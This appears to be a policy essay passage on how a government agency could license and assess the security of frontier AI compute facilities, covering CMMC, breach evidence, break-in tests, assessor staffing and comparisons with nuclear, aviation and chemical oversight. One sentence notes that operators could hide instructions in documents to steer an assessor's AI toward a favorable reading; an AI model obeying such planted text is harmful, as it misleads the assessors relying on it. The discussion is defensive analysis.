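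Level 3 is a large step up from Level 2 because it is designed on the assumption that a skilled attacker will sometimes get in, and it tests whether the company would notice. Government assessors from DIBCAC check its 24 added requirements, so the company cannot choose a lenient firm, at least for those.

The 24 requirements still give companies a lot of latitude. A company can satisfy the isolation requirement with software alone, and it can satisfy the testing requirement by holding a penetration test, even if the testers break in. It can also receive conditional status at Level 3 by meeting 20 of the 24 requirements. It then has 180 days to meet the rest. Seven requirements, including round-the-clock monitoring, must be met before a company gets conditional status, but it can defer penetration testing, threat hunting and isolation.

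None of the 24 requirements calls for two people to approve a sensitive operation, although one of the 11 that the Pentagon left out does. At a defense contractor, such a rule would be a nuisance whenever someone needed a drawing. At a frontier facility, few people ever need to copy the model weights, so the rule would cause little disruption and would make it much harder for one disloyal employee to steal them.

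Model weights also allow some defenses that would not work for drawings. A thief can copy a drawing in seconds, but a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave over a connection capped at one megabyte per second, which would give staff time to notice the theft. Level 3 does not require such a cap, because the Pentagon did not write it to protect files of that size.

No one appears to have tested how CMMC Level 3 compares with the security levels in RAND's report on model weights. The CMMC rule describes an attacker with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who keeps trying and adapts to the defense, which sounds much like the state hacking agencies of RAND's level 4. But requirements written with such an attacker in mind may not be enough to stop one. A company that met all 24 requirements would probably be a hard target for criminals, which is roughly RAND's level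 3, and would have some of what it needs for level 4. It would be far from level 5, which covers theft attempts that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

### Whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches

The obvious way to judge a certificate is to check whether organizations that hold it suffer fewer breaches. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for CMMC. The best-known figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five basic controls, such as firewalls and software updates. Its ordinary level requires a verified self-assessment, and a higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

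The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), found that certified organizations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organizations with the same policy. The UK government's press release *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* (February 2026) put the reduction for the previous year at 92%, "proving it works". But a minister had already used the 92% figure in October 2024, according to The Record, so it may be older than the press release suggests.

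Neither figure proves that the certificate prevented claims. Fewer than 1% of eligible British organizations held one in early 2024, and those that did were probably already more careful than the rest. Most of the certified organizations that DSIT surveyed thought they would have put the controls in place without certification. Some eligible firms also get cyber insurance free with the certificate, and a firm that didn't seek out its policy may forget to claim on it.

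In the same survey, though, 35% of the certified organizations said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. If those organizations also made far fewer claims, the result would be much harder to explain by careful firms choosing certification. The insurer could check this, and could also compare the ordinary certificate with Cyber Essentials Plus to see whether independent testing reduces claims further.

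*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, deals with the selection problem more directly, though it measures security controls and not certificates. It uses a compulsory government survey that asked Israeli firms which of 20 security measures they had and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past year. In the raw data, firms with more measures reported more attacks. Many had probably bought their defenses after an attack or because they were attractive targets.

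To get around this, the researchers used a cybersecurity directive the government issued in June 2017. Among 993 firms that knew about the directive, they compared those that said they had fully implemented it with those that had not. The attacks in the survey took place in 2019 or later, so firms that acted on the directive had probably improved their security before then.

| | Fully implemented the directive | Did not |
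|---|---|---|
| Firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of measures | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Handled an attack in the past year | 42% | 49% |

The firms that implemented the directive had 1.1 more measures on average and were 7 percentage points less likely to report an attack. If the extra measures account for the whole difference, each one cut the risk by about 6 points. The full model also adjusts for size, industry and other things that attract attackers. It estimates that adopting the six most basic measures lowers the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk.

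This method works only if implementing the directive affected attacks only through the number of measures. That is doubtful, because a firm that works through a government document of more than 140 pages may also have better staff and more attentive managers, so the estimate could be too high. The survey also counted failed attacks that security staff had to deal with, so it does not show how often attackers got in. Even so, the study is good evidence that basic controls help. Several of the six controls, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, resemble requirements in NIST SP 800-171.

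It is less clear whether certification makes organizations adopt such controls. DSIT surveyed 53 organizations that held ISO 27001, a widely used international security certificate, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, cited by Gandal and colleagues, found that ISO 27001 had mixed effects on technical security.

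Research on American hospitals suggests that the benefit of compliance depends on how good an organization's security already is. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance did not affect actual security at those with mature security operations. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Institutional Factors in Healthcare Data Breaches*, found that hospitals had fewer breaches when they built security deeply into their everyday IT work, although the benefit took time to appear.

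Large AI companies are probably more like the mature hospitals than like a machine shop with no security staff, so an assessment might do little to improve their security. It could still be worthwhile if the government learned from it which facilities were weak, but that requires better evidence than a list of controls.

Reported breaches would not provide that evidence either. A few dozen facilities would have too few thefts to compare, and operators of the best-defended sites might report the most incidents because they detect more of them.

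### Letting someone try to break in

An assessor could learn more about a facility by having skilled testers attack it. The operator could store a decoy file, as large as the real model weights and in the same kind of place, and the testers would try to copy it out of the building. The agency would learn whether they succeeded, how long it took and when the staff noticed.

A successful break-in proves that at least one route into a facility works, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the facility is secure. If testers tried 20 routes chosen at random and all of them failed, as many as 14% of all routes could still work, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers look for the best route instead of choosing at random, and they may spend years doing it, while testers have a few weeks and cannot bribe or threaten the staff.

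The agency can make up for some of this by giving the testers initial access, such as an ordinary employee's account or the access a cooling supplier has, and seeing how far they get. The testers then skip the slow work of getting in and test the defenses that would matter most if a state had already recruited an insider.

These tests carry risks. The testers' report would show an attacker how to steal from the facility, so very few people should see it. The testers would also need close supervision, since a mistake could interrupt a training run. An operator that expects to lose its license after a bad result will try to keep the test narrow. The agency should therefore set the terms of the test and let the operator keep running while it fixes most of the problems found, unless the testers reach the model weights.

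### Evidence that software collects

FedRAMP 20x suggests a cheaper way to shorten the gaps between visits. It asks cloud companies for evidence that software can collect repeatedly and other software can read. For example, an assessor can examine a program that lists every account that lacks a second login step, instead of watching two people log in. The program can then run every day.

If a control lapses at a random moment and the next check always catches it, the average delay is half the interval between checks:

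| Interval between checks | Average time before anyone notices |
|---|---|
| Three years | 18 months |
| One year | 6 months |
| One month | 15 days |
| One day | 12 hours |

In the earlier example, a daily check would have found the technician's forgotten exemption by the next day. CMMC Level 3 already requires automated inventories and tools that find misconfigured equipment, so an operator at that level would have much of the data for such a check.

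Software can only report on systems connected to it. An unlisted server produces no warnings, and a report that every known account is safe may look reassuring even if an unknown account is unsafe. The operator also controls the software and could alter its results. Assessors should test the reporting itself, for example by switching off the second login step on a harmless account and checking whether the agency gets an alert.

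Collecting the data also creates a risk, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained detailed daily reports from every frontier facility could see where each one was weak. Each operator could instead keep the detailed records on site and send the agency only the results and digital fingerprints of the records, like those CMMC uses.

### Visits without warning

Some weaknesses never appear in a computer's records, such as a door propped open on a hot night, a guard who waves through a familiar contractor, or the only person who knows how to cut off outside access being on holiday. An inspector who arrives unannounced might see them.

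A company knows in advance when its CMMC assessment will take place. If the assessors mark a requirement as unmet, the company can submit more evidence during the assessment and for 10 business days afterwards. This is fair to a company that has mislaid a document, but the result may reflect how well the company performs when it has time to prepare.

Suppose a facility neglects one of its rules on one day in ten. A single unannounced visit would have a 10% chance of falling on such a day. Four visits a year would have about a 34% chance of catching the lapse at least once, and 12 about a 72% chance. Visits are therefore a poor way to find rare lapses, but inspectors would soon catch a facility that is careless most of the time.

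A frontier facility cannot admit strangers, so the agency would have to vet its inspectors and register them with the operator in advance. Only the date of the visit would be a surprise. The agency could also make surprise requests remotely, such as asking for a list, within an hour, of everyone who had access to the model weights the previous Tuesday. A well-run facility should be able to provide this easily. If an operator needed a week, the agency would have found a serious problem without attempting a break-in.

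## How many assessors a few dozen facilities would need

A licensing agency would need people to carry out break-in tests, random rechecks and unannounced visits. CMMC needed thousands more assessors than it had. A few dozen frontier facilities would need roughly 100 assessors, though this estimate depends heavily on which facilities the law covers. The few specialists among them would probably be harder to find, because AI companies also want to hire them.

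### How many facilities would count

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that uses satellite images, building permits and company announcements to find data centers. Its latest list covers 99 AI data centers. Two of them, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, have more than a gigawatt of power for their computers. Many of the others are far smaller, so a licensing law would have to set a size threshold.

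Epoch measures a site's computing power by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match it. The largest site in the world had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and nearly 500,000 in February 2026. Each of these would be a plausible threshold, because each was recently the frontier. The records that Epoch AI published in June 2026 give these counts:

| Threshold (H100 equivalents) | Sites, end of June 2025 | Sites, June 11, 2026 | Sites, end of 2026 (projected) | Known chip owners, June 2026 |
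|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 25 | 34 | 9 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Counting facilities by power gives a similar result. *Map & projects*, a page that republishes Epoch's records, lists 29 sites with at least 100 megawatts, ten with at least 300 and four with at least 500.

Some of the projections were too optimistic. Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach about a million H100 equivalents by October, but its latest list gives 770,000. But the June records covered only 56 sites, and even the current list covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Large sites are harder to miss and Epoch has concentrated its search on the United States, so many of the missing sites are probably small or in other countries.

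Of the 34 sites projected for the end of 2026, 31 are in the United States. A US agency might therefore plan at first for about 40 facilities if it chose the lowest threshold, or about ten if it chose the middle one.

An agency could not rely on Epoch's figures alone to decide who needs a license. About one time in five, Epoch's estimate of a site's power supply for computing is off by more than a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site listed at 120 megawatts could easily be above or below a 100-megawatt threshold. The law would have to require operators to report their own capacity, and the agency could use satellite images and utility records to find any that did not.

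### Who operates them

Nine companies owned the chips at 24 of the 25 sites above the lowest threshold in June 2026, and Epoch did not name an owner for the other. Google had seven sites, Meta and Microsoft four each, Amazon three and SpaceXAI two. Oracle, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Alibaba had one each.

The company that owns the chips may not run the building or train the models. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch lists Anthropic as a user of six of the 25 sites, and three other companies own the chips at those six. If all six held copies of the same model's weights, a thief would only need to break into the least secure one. The agency would therefore need to keep a list of AI developers as well as operators, and to compare the assessments of sites that share a developer.

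### How fast the number grows

Twenty more sites crossed the lowest threshold in the year to June 2026, some new and some older sites that had grown. An agency with enough staff for the five sites of June 2025 would have needed five times as many people a year later.

Much of this growth comes from keeping the threshold fixed while the sites get bigger. The computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. If "frontier" instead meant at least a third as large as the world's largest site, the count would have risen only from five to nine over the same year. A relative threshold would keep the agency's workload manageable, but a site that still held the same valuable weights could drop out of licensing because a competitor built a bigger one. It would be safer to fix the threshold in law for a year or two at a time and let the agency raise it after considering which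 models the smaller sites hold.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for data centers of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026. Many will never open and some will have nothing to do with AI, but if builders completed a quarter of them and kept proposing sites at the same rate, about 40 more would open each year. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an agency would have about that long to prepare for a site after noticing that construction had started.

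### The staffing estimate

If each of 40 facilities is assessed once a year and a team of ten spends 12 weeks on each assessment, the work takes 4,800 person-weeks a year. If each assessor works 48 weeks a year, the agency needs 100 assessors, or ten teams that each visit four sites.

None of these inputs is certain. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | Assessors needed | High value | Assessors needed |
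|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | 10 | 25 | 80 | 200 |
| Assessments of each facility | One every three years | 33 | Two a year | 200 |
| Length of an assessment | 4 weeks | 33 | 16 weeks | 133 |
| Size of the team | 5 people | 50 | 15 people | 150 |
| Working time spent on assessments | All of it | 100 | Half of it | 200 |

Doubling any of the first four inputs doubles the answer, so the number of facilities matters most because it is the most uncertain. Its high value is eight times its low one, compared with six times for the frequency of assessments. The agency or the legislature would decide both. Team size, which people might argue about most, makes the least difference of the four.

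The estimate covers only the main assessment. Rechecking a fifth of each assessment would take roughly 20 more people, and a four-week break-in test by five people at every site would take about 17. But sites that belong to the same company often share login systems, staff vetting and remote administration, which a team could check once for the whole company. If checking these took four of the 12 weeks and ten companies owned the 40 sites, the main assessment would need 75 people instead of 100. The team would have to check the shared systems with particular care, because a flaw in them would expose every site the company runs.

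The licensing deadline can affect the number of assessors needed as much as anything in the table. If all 40 facilities needed a license within 24 weeks of the law taking effect, each team could finish only two, so the agency would need 20 teams, or 200 people. Half of them would have nothing to do afterwards. It would be better to stagger the deadlines, starting with the sites that hold the most valuable models. Ten teams could assess the first ten sites within 12 weeks and all 40 within 48.

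Even if the first four assumptions all took their high values, the agency would need 800 full-time assessors. CMMC had 633 certified assessors in December 2025, so that total is achievable, but few of those assessors would know how to check a frontier compute facility.

### What existing inspectors suggest

Nuclear security inspection is probably the closest comparison, because it also protects a small number of sites against determined attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at every operating plant. It now has them doing more targeted inspections, while reducing the size and frequency of the larger visits from its regional offices. Two residents at each of 40 compute facilities would be 80 people, not counting visiting specialists. That is close to the main estimate, although resident inspectors would spread their work over the year and see the site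 on ordinary days.

Visiting teams do the rest. The baseline security inspection of a reactor has 11 procedures, which inspectors carry out every one, two or three years. The work requires people who know physical security, cybersecurity, plant operations and the protection of nuclear material, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The NRC did 192 security inspections in 2018, according to Power Magazine. The country had about 60 nuclear power plants, so that was roughly three per plant.

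Twenty-one of the 192 were "force-on-force" inspections, in which a mock enemy attacks the plant and the guards try to stop it. The full program usually lasts two weeks, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021). A frontier facility may need twelve weeks because a compute assessor arriving for the first time would have to learn how the site works before testing it. Nuclear inspectors return often to plants that change slowly and that resident inspectors already know.

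DIBCAC is a comparison for cybersecurity alone. From October 2019 it could do more than 100 assessments a year, according to Manufacturing Technology Insights' *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC*. Each was a much lighter job than assessing an AI compute facility would be, because it checked a company, often a small or medium-sized one, against NIST SP 800-171. But a single government team could do two and a half times as many assessments a year as 40 facilities would need.

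None of this determines the size of a team, so the estimate of ten people is based on the work they would do. A reasonable team might have a leader, five people to check accounts, networks and software, and four specialists in subjects that ordinary security assessors seldom know.

### A few people with rare skills

Each of the four specialists would look for something that the rest of the team could miss:

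- A cluster engineer knows how thousands of AI chips share a model. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the engineer would know where it puts them and which machines can read them.
- A firmware specialist examines the low-level software inside chips and circuit boards. Many servers contain a small separate computer that lets staff control the machine remotely. Someone who tampers with it may keep control even after the operator erases the server and reinstalls everything.
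- A physical security specialist checks guards, locks, cameras and cable routes, and how the site keeps track of discarded drives.
- A counterintelligence specialist looks for ways a foreign government could recruit or pressure an employee, and judges whether the operator would notice.

If all four specialists stayed for the whole assessment, ten teams would need ten people in each specialty. But a firmware specialist may have only three weeks of work at a site. Forty sites a year would then require 120 weeks of firmware work, which three people could cover by moving from team to team. Sharing specialists this way in all four fields would cut the total from 100 assessors to about 70.

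With only three firmware specialists, though, the agency would lose a third of its firmware capacity if one left, and an AI company could make any of them a tempting offer. One or two extra people in each specialty would be a cheap precaution.

Higher pay would help, and operators could afford it through the pooled fees described earlier. At $300,000 a year per assessor, including overheads, 100 assessors would cost $30 million, or $750,000 per facility. At $1 million each, they would cost $2.5 million per facility, which is still small for a site worth billions. Government pay scales would be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

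The agency could also borrow staff from other agencies. The NRC's force-on-force teams include active-duty advisers from the military's Special Operations Command, who help judge both the site's guards and the mock attackers. A licensing agency could ask the FBI for a counterintelligence officer for three weeks at a time instead of recruiting one. But borrowed staff have other employers and may be least available during a crisis.

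At least some assessors would need security clearances, because the best information on how foreign governments steal technology is classified. A Top Secret clearance has commonly taken more than six months in recent years. If the agency started the clearance process when a 24-week deadline began, many of its assessors might not be cleared in time. The agency should begin vetting people before the law takes effect, and it could let uncleared assessors do work that does not need classified information.

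### Training and accreditation for 40 clients

The cost of writing the standard, preparing courses and examinations, and checking that assessors are competent barely depends on the number of clients. If this cost $10 million a year, 80,000 companies could share it for $125 each, while 40 facilities would pay $250,000 each. A frontier operator could afford that fee, though a machine shop could not. Epoch AI estimates that running just the two open buildings at Stargate Abilene cost about $186 million a year in March 2026, so the fee would be a little over 0.1% of that.

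The agency should still not copy CMMC's whole structure. An independent nonprofit with its own board, revenue plan and appeals process makes some sense for overseeing 92 firms, but it would be excessive for three and would depend on them for its fees. FedRAMP's arrangement would fit better, because its accreditor, A2LA, already existed and serves many other customers. The agency would pay only for the extra work on compute facilities.

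A standard written exam would also be poor value. If a fifth of 100 assessors left each year, about 20 replacements would take the exam. That is too few to show which questions distinguish good assessors from bad ones, and candidates could soon pass the questions on to each other.

DIBCAC's way of training its own assessors would suit a small group better. They complete nine modules of classroom teaching, practical tests and hands-on assessments before they assess any company, according to 2021 slides from its parent, the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA). The DCMA also calls DIBCAC the "de facto training entity" for assessors who check how defense contractors protect CUI. In April 2026, DIBCAC brought its assessors together for a week to make their judgments more consistent (Szoke, 2026, *DIBCAC training strengthens defense industrial base*). A group of 100 assessors could discuss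 the same difficult cases in one room, which might prevent disputes like the one over inactive accounts.

Apprentices would need sites to learn on. If each had to join two 12-week assessments before working unsupervised, training would take almost half a year. Getting a clearance would add six months, so an agency starting from nothing would need about a year to produce its first full teams.

### What AI tools could save

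AI tools could do some of the assessors' reading. As of 2026, for example, Epoch's researchers use AI to find and search local permit databases, although they sometimes still have to search and inspect documents themselves. An assessor could use similar tools to compare a security plan with thousands of configuration files and flag any discrepancies.

How far AI could reduce the number of assessors depends on how much of the assessment is paperwork. Suppose six of the 12 weeks go to reading documents and writing up results, and AI cuts that time by three quarters. The assessment would take seven and a half weeks, and the agency would need about 63 assessors instead of 100. Even if AI did all the paperwork instantly, the agency would still need 50, because someone would still have to spend the other six weeks on work such as interviewing the guards, opening the server cabinets and checking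 that what the operator described is really there.

Operators could also use AI to produce a polished 1,000-page security plan in an afternoon, which would give assessors more to read without making the facility safer. They could hide instructions in a document to steer the assessor's AI toward a favorable reading. Assessors would therefore need to check a sample of the AI's conclusions by hand, including some where it found that the facility met a requirement.

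The choice of AI model raises a conflict of interest because the companies that make the best models are also likely to use the licensed facilities. An assessor who sent Google's security plans to an OpenAI model would be giving sensitive information to a competitor, and one who used Google's model to assess Google would be relying on the company under review. A model with public weights, running on the assessor's own isolated computers, would avoid both problems, though it might be somewhat less capable.

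I'd expect AI to improve the quality of assessments more than it reduces the number of assessors. 

### Sites that open one building at a time

The estimate so far assumes that each facility is complete, but large data centers open in stages. In March 2026, Stargate Abilene had two buildings running. Two more looked complete but were not fully operational, workers were still working on a fifth, and a sixth had no cooling equipment, according to Epoch's records. The site had 206 megawatts of power for its computers then and 824 by November. Under a yearly schedule, an assessment made in March would still have been valid in November, but it would have covered only a quarter of the site's power capacity by then.

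Some sites will grow even more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) put that site at 369 megawatts in July and projected that it would reach 2,263 by the second quarter of 2028, with about ten times the computing power.

Before a building opens, assessors could check the walls, doors and cable routes while those are still easy to change, and inspect the servers' firmware as the machines arrive. They could also confirm that the cooling controls have no connection to the machines that will hold the model weights. In its notes on data center construction, Epoch assumes that a building typically takes 150 days to start operating after workers finish the roof. A 12-week assessment during that time would leave about nine weeks for repairs.

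Before a building opens, assessors cannot see whether guards follow the rules on a quiet night or whether staff respond to alarms. The agency could therefore grant a new building a provisional license once it passes the physical and technical checks, and send assessors back after about three months of operation. Until they had checked how the staff work, the operator could run the building but not keep its most valuable model weights there.

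A doubling in size does not necessarily make a site less secure. If a new building copies one that has already passed, with the same chips, networks and staff rules, most of the old findings still apply. A smaller change can be more dangerous, such as a new type of chip with unfamiliar firmware or a new supplier with remote access. A license should require a fresh check when any of these things happens:

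- The operator connects a new building to a network that can reach the weights.
- The site starts using a new kind of AI chip or a new remote maintenance supplier.
- Another AI developer begins using the site.
- The site's computing power has grown by half since the last full assessment.

These checks could be much shorter than a full assessment. If each of 40 sites opened two buildings a year, and five people spent three weeks on each building, the agency would need 25 more assessors. Construction would remain a risk between checks, because hundreds of temporary workers may be working next to a building that holds a frontier model. The assessors would have to assume that an attacker might already be on the construction site.

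Delay would cost operators far more than the assessors would. Epoch's figures for Abilene in March imply about $2.7 billion of computing equipment in each building. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, an idle building loses about $10 million a week. A spare ten-person team at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about as much as one building loses in two idle days.

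## Who should assess a licensed facility and who should decide

Even a generously staffed assessment costs little compared with leaving a facility idle, so cost should not determine whether the assessors work for a private firm or for the government. It matters more whether they can report honestly without being penalized and whether anyone acts on their findings.

### The argument for copying the contractor model

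A supporter of CMMC or FedRAMP could argue for the same arrangement at frontier compute facilities from five premises:

1. Outside checks are more reliable than self-attestation.
2. Private assessors can be competent.
3. Private assessors can be independent of the companies they assess.
4. The government cannot staff the work itself.
5. A company that fails an assessment will face consequences.

Anyone who accepts all five should want an accredited private firm, hired by the operator, to assess each facility.

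Outside checks catch errors that self-attestation misses, as DIBCAC, a government team, did at LOGZONE and a consultant did at MORSE. Neither was acting as a C3PAO, and the consultant had no certificate to grant. These cases are good evidence for having an outsider check, but they don't favor any particular way of hiring one. The case for an outside check doesn't depend on the number of facilities.

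Private assessors can also do good technical work. Gujarat's private auditors became far more accurate after the rules changed, and the inspector general's audit of C3PAOs found poor record-keeping at the Cyber AB but did not find that assessors were incompetent. There is much less evidence about frontier AI, because no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The case for private assessors' competence also weakens a little when there are few facilities, because assessors learn by repetition. A CMMC team could visit 12 companies a year, while a team assessing frontier facilities would visit about four sites. Government inspectors would have the same difficulty.

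Assessors of AI compute facilities would be much less independent than assessors of contractors, because a single operator could supply most of an assessor's licensing income. The GCC High case and the Gujarat audit experiment suggest that accrediting assessors is not enough to solve this problem. Assessors can be independent only if someone other than the operator chooses them.

The Pentagon relies on private firms to assess contractors because it has too few inspectors of its own. That reason hardly applies to 40 AI compute facilities, which would need only about 100 assessors. The government would still have trouble hiring a few specialists, such as firmware engineers, because AI companies can easily offer them more money.

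The government has a poor record of imposing consequences even on contractors. The Pentagon suspended mandatory assessments just before companies would have started losing contracts over them, and FedRAMP approved GCC High because agencies already depended on it. Consequences would be even harder to impose on AI facilities because there are so few of them. The Pentagon can usually buy from another machine shop if one loses its certificate, but if one of the largest AI sites closes, there may be no spare capacity anywhere to replace it.

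The contractor model therefore loses its main advantage, capacity, just as its conflicts of interest get worse. Government inspectors would not necessarily do better, and three older programs show some of the ways they can fail.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The owner of a nuclear plant cannot dismiss its two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resident inspectors or hire more lenient ones. The inspectors are therefore independent of the operator, but independence alone does not make this the obvious model for a compute license.

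In 2026 the commission decided to inspect much less. On March 25 it voted for changes that, together with earlier and proposed cuts, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC. On April 3 it approved a new approach to security inspections that uses about half the previous resources (NRC, 2026). Some of the reduction had already begun without a vote. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that in 2025 the staff told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure. Inspectors had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum.

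By 2028, plant owners will take over leading the mock attacks from the NRC, which will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that Congress required the NRC-led program after the September 11 attacks. It links the change to growing interference by the Trump administration.

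The NRC has a reasonable case. Its review covered 25 years in which plants' performance improved, and it found areas where inspections took a lot of time and turned up very little. Plants must still correct every violation. But inspections may turn up little because they prevent problems, and it's hard to tell whether they do until after they stop. A compute licensing agency would not have 25 years of results to base such a decision on.

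Resident inspectors are independent of the plant's owner, but their agency is still subject to political pressure. A licensing law could partly protect them by setting a minimum number of visits and break-in tests and requiring the agency to lead the tests. Without that last requirement, a later administration could hold the same number of tests but let the operators run them.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

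The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on private industry more than CMMC does. Its Organization Designation Authorization program lets a manufacturer's employees do some of the agency's certification work on the manufacturer's own aircraft. Boeing held this authorization when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX included new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Two of the planes crashed, partly because their flight controls had a design flaw. The crashes killed 346 people and led to a 20-month grounding, according to Air Freight News' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*.

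The FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but weaknesses in it led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. A panel with experts from nine certification agencies, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, came to a similar view. It thought that delegation did not in itself make flying less safe if the FAA stayed closely involved, but in this case the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

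Some of the people doing the checking also had conflicting duties. One whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare engines to pass tests that he also ran on the FAA's behalf. CMMC's rules on advice forbid this overlap, so the comparison is a little unfair to private assessors.

The FAA kept the final decision, but this did not help much because the officials who signed did not understand what they were approving. The inspector general also found that the agency was short of engineers. An agency that relies on private technical work needs enough of its own experts to notice when an assessor has left something out, and those experts need to be involved early enough to ask about the omission.

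Fixing this took years. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. A later expert panel made 53 more, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

### The backlog at chemical plants

The Department of Homeland Security used government staff to review chemical plants' security plans under a program to protect the plants from terrorists. About 37,000 facilities reported their chemicals to the department, which rated about 2,900 of them high-risk, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2015). In April 2013, GAO reported a backlog of seven to nine years in reviewing the plans.

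By July 2015, about 900 plans were left, according to The Washington Times (2015), and GAO expected the department to finish them in nine to 12 months. The staff could therefore clear 75 to 100 plans a month once they had a workable process. At that pace, 40 plans would take about two weeks, although reviewing a plan takes far less work than the 12-week assessment a frontier facility would need. The backlog is a much stronger warning for a program with thousands of sites than for one with a few dozen.

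The department also relied on facilities' own figures to decide which were dangerous and did not check them, which would be a problem in a program of any size. GAO estimated that about 2,700 of 6,400 facilities with some risk of a toxic release had misreported the area they could harm. One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported a danger zone of 0.9 miles, when the true figure was probably at least 2.4. A compute licensing agency could similarly misjudge who needs a license if it let operators report their own size without checking it against power records.

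The department had also spent eight years getting plants into the program without documenting how it would deal with those that broke their approved security plans. Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023.

### Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies

Most recent proposals for auditing AI companies cover developers and their models, but they have to settle the same question about who picks the auditor. The most detailed is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They describe four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

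- At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At level 2, they gather direct evidence over months and can catch basic failures in security, but not a long-running effort to hide something.
- At level 3, several accredited auditors monitor the whole company for years, and the money has to come from somebody other than the company.
- At level 4, independently selected teams make unannounced visits and could detect determined cheating. Government involvement would probably be necessary.

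Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought neither of the higher levels was feasible yet. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a body to audit the auditors.

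Their levels are useful here because they tie the rule on who pays the auditor to the stakes. Under them, the company may pay the auditor for a modest check, but not when somebody will rely on the result even if the company might be lying. A compute license meant to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services surely belongs in the second group.

Legislators have been less strict. Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A bill before the New York State Senate (2026) would at first let developers choose any auditor without a financial stake in them, but only state-accredited auditors from 2029. Besides its licensed verifiers,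 the House's *FRONTIER Act* would have a second kind of auditor check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework.

| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Rule on payment |
|---|---|---|
| New York bill, before 2029 | The developer | Cannot depend on the result |
| New York bill, from 2029 | The developer, from accredited firms | Cannot depend on the result |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | The developer | Cannot depend on the result |
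| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from licensed firms | Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts and funding |
| Brundage and colleagues, level 3 | Left open, with rules against shopping for auditors | Somebody other than the developer pays |

A ban on paying for results still leaves auditors dependent on the developer for future work.

The FRONTIER Act does better on what happens after a developer hires a verifier. Verifiers would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any limits on what they could see. Commerce could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. Developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client, so the bill avoids CMMC's mistake of setting the date before anyone knew how many assessors there would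 be.

The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct. Good firms might refuse the work without this protection, but it gives them less reason to be careful, since their main remaining risk is losing their license. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, which seems a real loss given how many false security claims employees have exposed.

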